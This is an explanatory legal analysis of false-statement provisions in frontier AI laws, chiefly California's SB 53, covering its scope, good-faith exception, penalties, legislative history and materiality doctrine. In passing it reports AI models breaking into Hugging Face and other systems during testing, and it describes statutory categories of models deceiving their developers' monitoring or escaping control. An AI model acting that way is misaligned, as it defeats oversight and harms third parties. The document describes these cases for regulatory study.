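# False and misleading statement provisions in enacted frontier AI laws

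## What do frontier AI laws require developers to say, and why punish false statements?

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four such laws contain false-statement provisions, which penalize developers for false or misleading statements, or incorrect or incomplete information, about an AI system or its risks. The four laws are the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53, after its bill number), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. These provisions matter a good deal in the three US states, because the state laws set no level of safety that a model must reach before release. They mainly require developers to write down how they handle the gravest risks, follow what they wrote,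 and report what they find.

### Frontier models, and who knows their risks

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad range of data and can adapt to many tasks. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* lists software development, scientific research, education and public services among the uses of the strongest ones. The state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun training such a model. If the developer and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. These definitions come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the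 general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat them almost word for word.

The laws in all three states address catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must concern a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage, with a frontier model contributing materially to the harm. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to one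 patient at a time, as well as a collapse in share prices.

EU law covers more models than the American laws do. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts the most capable in a class "with systemic risk." The threshold for that class is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can designate smaller models for the class. European developers must also consider more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

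Outsiders struggle even to determine which models exceed the compute thresholds. According to CSIS, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10^26 operations and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. The developer has the actual figure for each model. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, the law directs it to aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify.

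Risk is harder for outsiders to see than computing power. The developer decides which dangerous abilities to test for, runs the tests and keeps the logs, and its own staff may use the model for some time before anyone outside can try it. Companies also have much of the relevant expertise, a premise of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Public oversight teams are small. The EU's model evaluation unit, for example, had 36 staff in the week before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

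Authorities can also learn of incidents late. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Current and former OpenAI employees had already described AI companies' obligations to share what they know about risks as "weak" in a June 2024 open letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited in its analysis of an earlier bill.

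### The documents

SB 53 answers this gap with four documents, and New York and Illinois call for the same four.

A frontier AI framework describes how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers have to publish one. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The developer picks its own thresholds and safeguards but must then comply with them. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

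Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model or substantially modified version. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Developers may include this information in a system card or model card, the technical document they usually publish at release.

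Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state body, which in California is the Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the developer is likely to see such deception. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states require them to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

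The fourth document is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its own models. Large frontier developers send it to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and it stays confidential. California's final amendments to SB 53 removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers may also redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years.

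Under the EU's AI Act, the statement that matters is often an answer to a regulator, whereas in California it may be a paragraph on a company's website. All providers of general-purpose models must have technical documentation and a copyright policy. Those whose models carry systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The AI Office can demand documents and information, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

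### What a false report would do

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until safeguards are in place. Its testers find that its new model can do this. Fixing the problem would take three months, and a competitor is about to launch. The developer releases the model on schedule and writes in its transparency report that the tests found no dangerous ability.

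That report has every heading the law requires. It looks the same as one from an honest developer with a harmless model, and an official cannot tell them apart without the test logs. Customers connect the model to their products. Legislators who use such reports to decide whether stricter rules are needed conclude that they are not. If the report were missing, an official would at least have asked why. The developer that took the three months to fix its model has also fallen behind the one that lied, so the law discourages developers from making such fixes. A false-statement provision penalizes false content in the report, whereas a duty only to publish might catch only a missing report.

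Penalties for false statements can also lead developers who fear lawsuits to say less or write more vaguely. SB 53 gives them room to say less because it only encourages disclosure beyond the required list. The state laws partly address this problem by exempting statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. California's legislators added this exception in the same late amendments.

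### From voluntary promises to law

Companies first produced most of these documents voluntarily. In May 2024, sixteen leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to test their models and set up safety protocols; four more joined later. The results were uneven. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The California Legislature similarly found in SB 53 that publishing a framework had become industry best practice, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

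California's first attempt at a binding law, SB 1047, would have required much more than disclosure. It would have covered models trained with at least $100 million worth of computing power. Developers would have had to put safety protocols in place before training began, build in a way to shut the model down completely and undergo yearly independent audits, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in part that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove as dangerous.

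Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill. Under its "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get the means to check their claims. Ziosi explains that this approach appeals because rules may entrench the wrong policy if written too early and leave people exposed if written too late, so the law should first produce evidence. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Three weeks after the working group's report, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency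 Measure* announced that SB 53 would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties.

The laws depend more on developers' own statements than on outside verification. According to CSIS, California legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. A large developer in California therefore only has to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Without a mandatory check in advance, the law relies on the threat of a penalty afterwards. Illinois kept a mandatory annual audit, but it does not start until 2028.

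New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law, but the version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

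### The four laws in force or about to be

| Law | Signed | Applies from | Enforcing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | In stages from 2 February 2025 | AI Office for general-purpose models; mainly national competent authorities for other AI systems |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | January 2026 | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for registration |
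| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for registration |

The Illinois signing date comes from *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). In the EU, duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Rules for high-risk AI systems, which have sensitive uses and are mostly supervised by national competent authorities, were due in August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The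 AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

CSIS's comparison includes no other enacted frontier law, though Michigan and Massachusetts were discussing similar bills in mid-2026. The comparison does not cover South Korea's AI Basic Act, so it does not show whether that law has a false-statement provision.

### Four questions about enforceability

A prohibition on lying can be very hard to enforce, even though it is easy to write. Four questions bear on whether an authority could win a case under any of these provisions and whether winning would matter.

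1. Which statements are covered? A provision may reach anything a developer says in public, including a blog post or an executive's interview, or only what it tells a regulator. Subject matter counts too. A lie about a chatbot's effect on teenagers is not obviously a lie about catastrophic risk.

2. What state of mind must the authority show? The developer may have lied knowingly, been careless or made an honest mistake. The good-faith exception in the state laws makes this a live issue in almost any case, since a developer will nearly always say that it believed its own report.

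3. How can the authority prove the falsehood? Claims about risk are often forecasts or judgements, and the test results that would contradict them sit on the developer's servers. The state laws also require a statement to be false or misleading "materially", which usually means to a degree that matters to the decision of the person addressed, and they do not say who that person is. Evidence may have to come from employees, auditors or the unredacted files that developers must keep.

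4. What is the sanction? A penalty deters if it is large next to what the developer gains by the falsehood, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. It also matters who may bring the case, because a provision that only one office can enforce depends on that office's budget and priorities.

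## What does California's law forbid, and whom can it punish?

SB 53 added California's false-statement provision to the state's Business and Professions Code as section 22757.12(e). Paragraph (1)(A) bars every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its frontier models pose or how it manages that risk. Paragraph (1)(B) bars large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented and complied with their frontier AI framework. Paragraph (2) contains the good-faith exception to both bans.

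The penalties are in a different section, 22757.15, and apply to fewer companies than the duties do. The enacted provisions work together as follows.

| Duty | Binds | Good-faith exception | Penalty applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | Yes | Large frontier developers |
| Make no such statement about implementing or complying with the framework | Large frontier developers | Yes | Large frontier developers |
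| Comply with one's own framework | Large frontier developers | No | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a compliant transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must add risk summaries | No | Large frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No | Large frontier developers |

### Which statements count?

Neither ban mentions a medium or an audience, so both probably cover statements made outside the documents the act requires. A developer could argue that they don't, because the rest of section 22757.12 deals with frameworks, transparency reports and summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, but the act's wording makes that argument hard to sustain. The redaction rule in the next subdivision applies only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the section, so the drafters knew how to limit a rule to documents. The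 penalty section lists making a forbidden statement separately from failing to publish a compliant document. Section 5 of the act also directs courts to construe it liberally.

If courts accept the broader reading, a developer can breach the bans through a podcast interview with its chief executive, a social media post or a slide shown to a customer. Confidential filings such as the internal-use summaries also count, because the bans do not depend on publication, though outsiders are unlikely to spot a false one. Testimony to a legislative committee also fits the wording, but California law gives statements in legislative proceedings a privilege against many civil claims, and SB 53 does not settle whether that privilege would defeat a penalty action.

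Both bans apply to the developer, and the act has no rule on when an employee's words count as the company's. A chief executive's remarks on a conference stage almost certainly do, but a safety researcher's posts from a personal account may not. The act does not penalize the individual speaker in either case.

A breach also requires a statement, so a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model and says nothing does not violate the bans. A large developer that stayed silent when it released the model would, however, break its duty to summarize the result. It is harder to say whether a partial account is misleading. The bans cover exaggeration as well as false reassurance. A developer that overstated its model's ability to design pathogens, perhaps to impress investors or sway legislators, would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk.

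### How much does the ban on catastrophic-risk statements cover?

The definition of catastrophic risk keeps most statements about AI safety outside paragraph (1)(A). *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that an earlier draft would have covered more. Although that draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, twice the enacted figure, it counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and it treated the capacity to "assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability.

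Both changes affect which false statements the law forbids. Suppose a model, running without supervision, defrauds 300 companies of $5 million each. Under the July wording, the whole $1.5 billion scheme would have counted. Under the enacted wording, the developer can argue that there were 300 incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold. The enacted law counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. A developer that lied about how much its model helps human hackers would therefore probably not breach paragraph (1)(A), unless the lie also concerned weapons or the model escaping control.

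The act excludes several other kinds of risk from the definition. One exclusion covers information that a model gives out if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer accused of hiding that its model explains how to make a nerve agent could reply that a chemistry textbook does too. The case would then depend on how similar the two explanations are, and it is debatable whether a model that answers follow-up questions provides information in a form "substantially similar" to a textbook's. The act also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

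The definition also makes falsity harder to prove. If a developer announces that its model "poses no catastrophic risk," the Attorney General can prove the statement false only by establishing that there was a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale the act describes, which requires expert evidence about an event that has not happened. Claims about the *management* of catastrophic risk are easier to test. For example, "Outside biologists tested this model for six weeks" is a claim about the past that emails, invoices or the biologists' testimony could disprove. A careful prosecutor would probably build a case under (1)(A) on claims of that kind.

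### Why claims about a framework are easier to disprove

Under paragraph (1)(B), the Attorney General can show that a statement was false without arguing about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General compares the company's records with what the developer's published framework says it will do and with the developer's claim that it did so. If the framework requires a safety committee to approve each release and the committee never met, a claim of compliance is false whether or not the model was dangerous.

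How much this helps depends on how specific the developer made its framework, because the act does not set a required level of detail. A developer's claim to have kept its promise is easy to check if it promised to run a named test before every release, but nearly impossible to disprove if it promised only to "consider appropriate evaluations," because almost nothing would break that promise. The July draft would have required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail," but the enacted text dropped those words. Ziosi includes the level of detail in frameworks among the early implementation choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

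Developers can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days to publish the changes. Until they do, the public may be reading the old version, and a developer that claimed compliance could say it meant the new one. The act does not state which version governs, although a reader who could see only the old one would have good reason to feel misled.

It is also unclear whether the act covers promises about smaller harms. The act defines a frontier AI framework as protocols for catastrophic risks. Companies may include commitments on fraud or mental health in the same published policy, and a developer could argue that those commitments are not legally part of the framework.

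### What the good-faith exception requires

The exception covers a statement only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith. It therefore does not protect a careless claim that the developer sincerely believed, or a plausible claim that the developer privately believed was false. Since neither ban contains a word such as "knowingly," the Attorney General does not have to prove intent to deceive. In practice, the exception makes the bans close to a negligence rule that also covers bad faith.

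SB 53 does not say who must prove good faith. Courts often place the burden of proving an exception on the party that relies on it. That would help the Attorney General, because the company holds the evidence of what it believed. The act does assign burdens in retaliation cases, where an employee must show that protected whistleblowing contributed to the employer's action, and the developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. Because the act has no such rule for false statements, the parties in the first case could begin by disputing who bears the burden.

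Whether the exception applies depends on the circumstances when the developer made the statement. A developer that reasonably reports on Monday that its safeguards hold does not become liable for that report if a test defeats them on Friday. The act imposes no general duty to correct earlier statements, and it allows but does not require developers to amend incident reports. But if the developer repeats the claim the following week, it makes a new statement, this time knowing the test result. The act does not settle whether leaving the old claim on a website counts as repeating it.

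### The duty to follow one's own framework

The duty to comply with the framework, in section 22757.12(a), is separate from the bans on false statements and in some ways easier to enforce. The Attorney General does not have to prove a false statement, the duty is not qualified by the word "materially", and the good-faith exception does not apply because it covers only subdivision (e).

A developer can breach both duties in releasing a single model. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test each new model for knowledge useful in making weapons. It skips the test to meet a launch date, then writes in its transparency report that the laboratory finished its work and that the release followed the framework. Skipping the test breaches the compliance duty. The claim that the release followed the framework breaches paragraph (1)(B), and the claim about the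 laboratory probably also breaches (1)(A), since it concerns how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

The Attorney General might add a fourth count, because a transparency report that misstates the role of third-party evaluators is arguably not a "compliant document." Pleading the case that way would avoid the good-faith exception. The developer could reasonably reply that the legislature cannot have meant to create an exception that a prosecutor can avoid by relabeling the claim.

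If the developer had admitted in its report that it skipped the test, it would have breached only the compliance duty, so the law treats an admitted breach more leniently than a concealed one. But an admission also gives the Attorney General evidence for a case, and a company that doubts anyone will find out may prefer to conceal the breach.

A developer can also breach the bans while fully following its framework. For example, it could run the test its framework requires but tell journalists that the test was far more rigorous than it was, a false statement that the compliance duty does not cover.

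### Redacted text as evidence

An honest redaction is not a false statement, but a report that redacts the one alarming result and leaves the reassuring ones might still mislead. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, and it can serve as evidence of what the report left out.

The five-year retention rule covers only what a developer redacts from a published document, so it does not cover test logs, drafts or internal messages. Large developers have to publish only summaries of their risk assessments. A company that leaves a bad result out of a summary has not redacted anything, so the rule does not require it to keep that result.

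SB 53 does not give the Attorney General a specific right to see the retained text either. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies and would have required developers to keep the results of their pre-release assessments. Under SB 53, the Attorney General has to rely on general investigative powers, or sue and obtain the files through discovery, which is workable only once someone suspects a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

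The act prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer violated the act, including by making a false statement, and reports it to the Attorney General. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer or press officer who knows that a published claim is untrue, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

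### Who pays, and how much?

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's "severity." Only the Attorney General may sue for it, so customers who relied on a false report and competitors who paid for honest testing cannot claim it. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, points out in a press release that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

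The act does not define "violation" or list factors for judging severity. If a company makes the same false claim in a system card, a blog post and an interview, a court could find one violation or three, making the maximum penalty $1 million or $3 million. In the skipped laboratory test example, the maximum might be $2 million if the court counted the missed test and the false report as one violation each, or $4 million if it accepted all four counts. There is no minimum, so a judge who thought a falsehood was minor could impose a very small penalty. The $1 million maximum for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, because that category starts at $500 million.

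The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk violates paragraph (1)(A) but faces no penalty under SB 53. This gap could matter for a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and trained a frontier model but has little revenue, because money from investors doesn't count as revenue. It could also matter for a fast-growing company, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027. If it lied in 2026, the penalty section did not cover it at the time.

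The smaller developer's breach still has some legal effect, because its covered employees can report the false statement and keep their protection against retaliation. The breach might also support a case under another statute, since section 5 of SB 53 adds its duties to those under other laws and preserves existing remedies. The most likely one is the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which can treat a breach of a different law as an unlawful practice. A developer would object that the legislature chose to penalize only large companies and that a court should not undo that choice. But the clause giving the Attorney General sole power to sue refers only to the "civil penalty described in this section," so it does not limit other remedies.

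Section 22757.15 also does not authorize injunctions, such as an order to withdraw a false report, publish a correction or stop selling a model. Elsewhere in SB 53, covered employees who suffer retaliation can ask for temporary or preliminary injunctions, which remain in force during an appeal. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek injunctions along with damages. The omission from SB 53's penalty section therefore looks deliberate. To seek a correction rather than a penalty, the Attorney General would need to find the power in another law, again most plausibly the Unfair Competition Law.

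### What the bill lost in 2025

SB 53 began as a bill about a public computing cluster and whistleblowers. Amendments in July 2025 added the ban on false statements along with the transparency rules. The July text had no good-faith exception and no separate ban on false claims about a framework. It applied to "large developers," which then meant anyone who had trained a model above the computing threshold, whatever their revenue. The penalty amount was still blank.

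The committee then strengthened the bill by adding annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The committee also proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to exempt start-ups.

Most of the retreat came in amendments dated 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing six days later, lists the changes and attributes them to opponents' concerns. Several weakened the false-statement provision directly or took away the means of proving a case:

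- The bill gained the good-faith exception.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and a tiered scale gave way to the single reference to severity.
- The independent audits disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for a large frontier developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, which left outside testers and auditors uncovered.
- The Attorney General lost the power to update by regulation which developers the law covers.

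Removing the audits probably did the most to make the law harder to enforce. A $10 million penalty is of little use if the Attorney General cannot find the false statement, and an annual outside audit of framework compliance would have produced the evidence that paragraph (1)(B) calls for. The committee described the new enforcement scheme as "much more lenient" than SB 1047's, which would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and 30% for repeat offenses. Those limits would be $10 million and $30 million for a model with $100 million of training compute. San Francisco Public Press reported that late amendments had removed strong liability, transparency and financial provisions amid heavy industry lobbying.

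The September draft added a ban on false claims about framework compliance, which the July text did not include. This ban may turn out to be the more useful of the two.

### Supporters and opponents

The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labor unions, the University of California, Common Sense Media and many AI safety organizations supported it. Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. It argued in its letter that without SB 53, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs, and said it already followed most of the required practices. A company that already follows most of the rules has a commercial interest in binding its rivals to them, though that does not make its argument wrong.

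The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress and Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter, they objected that a company could face a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error." They asked that companies get at least 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty, and that enforcement focus on material failures.

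Legislators did not grant the 60 days. The objection is weak against the false-statement bans, which already require materiality and excuse reasonable mistakes. It is stronger against the duties to publish documents, report incidents and follow the framework, where the only protections for a trivial mistake are the judge's view of its severity and the Attorney General's discretion not to sue. The three associations also complained that the bill focused on company size when small developers can build dangerous models. The enacted text can be criticized from both directions on this point, because it forbids small frontier developers to lie about catastrophic risk but exempts them from the penalty.

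### Changes proposed and passed in 2026

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 in 2025, was the first major AI company to call for amending it. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI proposed defining as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout model development.

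The request followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models under internal testing. State officials concluded that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception only if the model deceives its own developer. The July draft of the bill would also have covered loss of control that damaged property. Mission Local reported that breaches by Anthropic and Meta models also fell outside the law. A spokesperson for Newsom told the outlet that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

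As Constantin describes it, OpenAI's proposal would leave the false-statement bans unchanged. The bans would still apply to more statements, because each new monitoring duty produces reports that may be false. They also do not depend on the incident threshold. A developer with no duty to report a break-in can still breach paragraph (1)(A) if it chooses to discuss the break-in and misdescribes how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI published its request ten days before the legislature's two-year session ended on 31 August, which left little time to act on it.

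Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits that law covers. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance opposed them, arguing that separate California rules would add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing.

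These laws do not restore the audits that SB 53 lost, because the framework in SB 813 is voluntary, as Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, explains in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. They could still help with false statements. If a developer hires a verification organization and then misreports its findings, it has made a claim about its management of catastrophic risk that a witness outside the company knows is false. But a developer that expects bad findings can decline to hire a verification organization.

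On 18 September Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), but only legislation can change the wording of section 22757.12(e) or raise the $1 million ceiling. The next scheduled occasion for considering legislation is 1 January 2027, when the Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due. A lower revenue threshold would make the penalty section apply to more developers, but the department can only recommend one.

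## When is a statement about AI risk materially false or misleading?

SB 53 does not define "materially," "false" or "misleading," and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have interpreted those words in section 22757.12(e). The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading its customers and the public, but its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute.

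The first judge to apply the bans will have to borrow from other areas of law. US securities law is the most likely source, because its rules use almost the same words and courts have debated their meaning for decades. Both sides would cite securities cases, but a California judge would not have to follow them and could turn to the state's tort or consumer law instead.

### Important to whom?

The leading test of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). TSC's board wanted to sell the company to National Industries, which already owned 34% of it. A shareholder complained that the proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes, left out facts about National's influence and about the price. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court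 thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important when deciding how to vote, though not proof that the fact would have changed a vote. This means the fact must be likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information in that shareholder's eyes.

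Most of the TSC test would work under SB 53, because it is objective and excuses small errors such as a wrong release date. But the test assumes a particular reader making a particular decision, and SB 53 specifies neither. The California Legislature hints at several readers in the act's findings, which call for accurate information for "the government and the public" and mention protecting consumers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its September 2025 analysis, quotes passages from the California working group's report that add outside experts and companies that build on a model.

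The outcome of a case could depend on which reader the court has in mind. Suppose practicing virologists average 50% on a virology test, and a developer reports that its model scored 40% when it scored 55%. A biosecurity official would see that the true score puts the model above the experts' average instead of below it. Most members of the public would not know how to interpret either score.

One sensible solution is to judge importance from the perspective of the person the developer was addressing. That would be the official who receives a confidential filing, the customer who sees a sales slide, or the public for a report on a website. Tort law offers some support for this. Its usual test, which the Supreme Court discussed in *TSC*, is whether a reasonable person would attach importance to the fact in choosing a course of action, whatever that action is. If a document has several audiences,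 the Attorney General would argue that a falsehood important to any one of them is enough. *TSC* also helps that argument, because the Court resolved doubts about importance in favor of the people the rule protects, partly on the ground that management controls what the document contains.

SB 53 also uses "material" in other senses. A catastrophic risk must be a "material risk" to which the model would "materially contribute." Those phrases concern the size of the risk and the model's part in it, while "materially false" concerns how much the falsehood matters to a reader. A developer that greatly exaggerates a tiny risk could therefore make a materially false statement even though no material risk exists.

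Catastrophes are also uncertain, so their importance is harder to judge than a past event's. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, then agreed to one in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold their stock in the meantime sued. The Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. It rejected a rule that merger talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure.

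Under SB 53 the magnitude is always large, so a low probability can be enough. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of an incident that destroys $20 billion of property is an expected loss of $20 million a year, which an insurer or a state official would want to know about. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well, but *Basic* suggests a practical substitute. To judge how likely a merger was, the Court looked for signs of interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers. A court could similarly ask whether a developer's safety staff took a test result to the board, or whether executives considered delaying the launch because of it. Either would make it harder for the developer to argue that the result was trivial.

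*Basic* also limits the bans in developers' favor. The Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's reasoning that a company makes a fact material by denying it. A developer that lies by denying an unimportant test failure has therefore not made a materially false statement.

### Half-truths, omissions and silence

A statement is false if it does not match the facts. A literally true statement can be misleading if it leads the reader to believe something false. For example, "Outside experts tested this model for biological risks" is true if two consultants spent an afternoon testing it, but most readers would imagine more thorough testing.

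An incomplete statement breaches SB 53's bans only when the omission makes the rest misleading. A false statement made by honest mistake also breaches the bans unless the error was immaterial or the developer qualifies for the good-faith exception.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a "pure omission" does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required the disclosure. Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main federal rule against securities fraud, prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's actual statements misleading. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, and the company's filings did not discuss a coming international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel that threatened demand for that storage. Investors sued, arguing that federal disclosure rules had required Macquarie to discuss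 the limit. Under the Court's decision, investors have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents that he had dessert, which is a half-truth, whereas never mentioning the cake would be a pure omission.

This distinction applies to section 22757.12(e) with little change. The section bans a misleading "statement" and has no separate clause on omissions, so the case for excluding pure silence is at least as strong as it is under Rule 10b-5(b).

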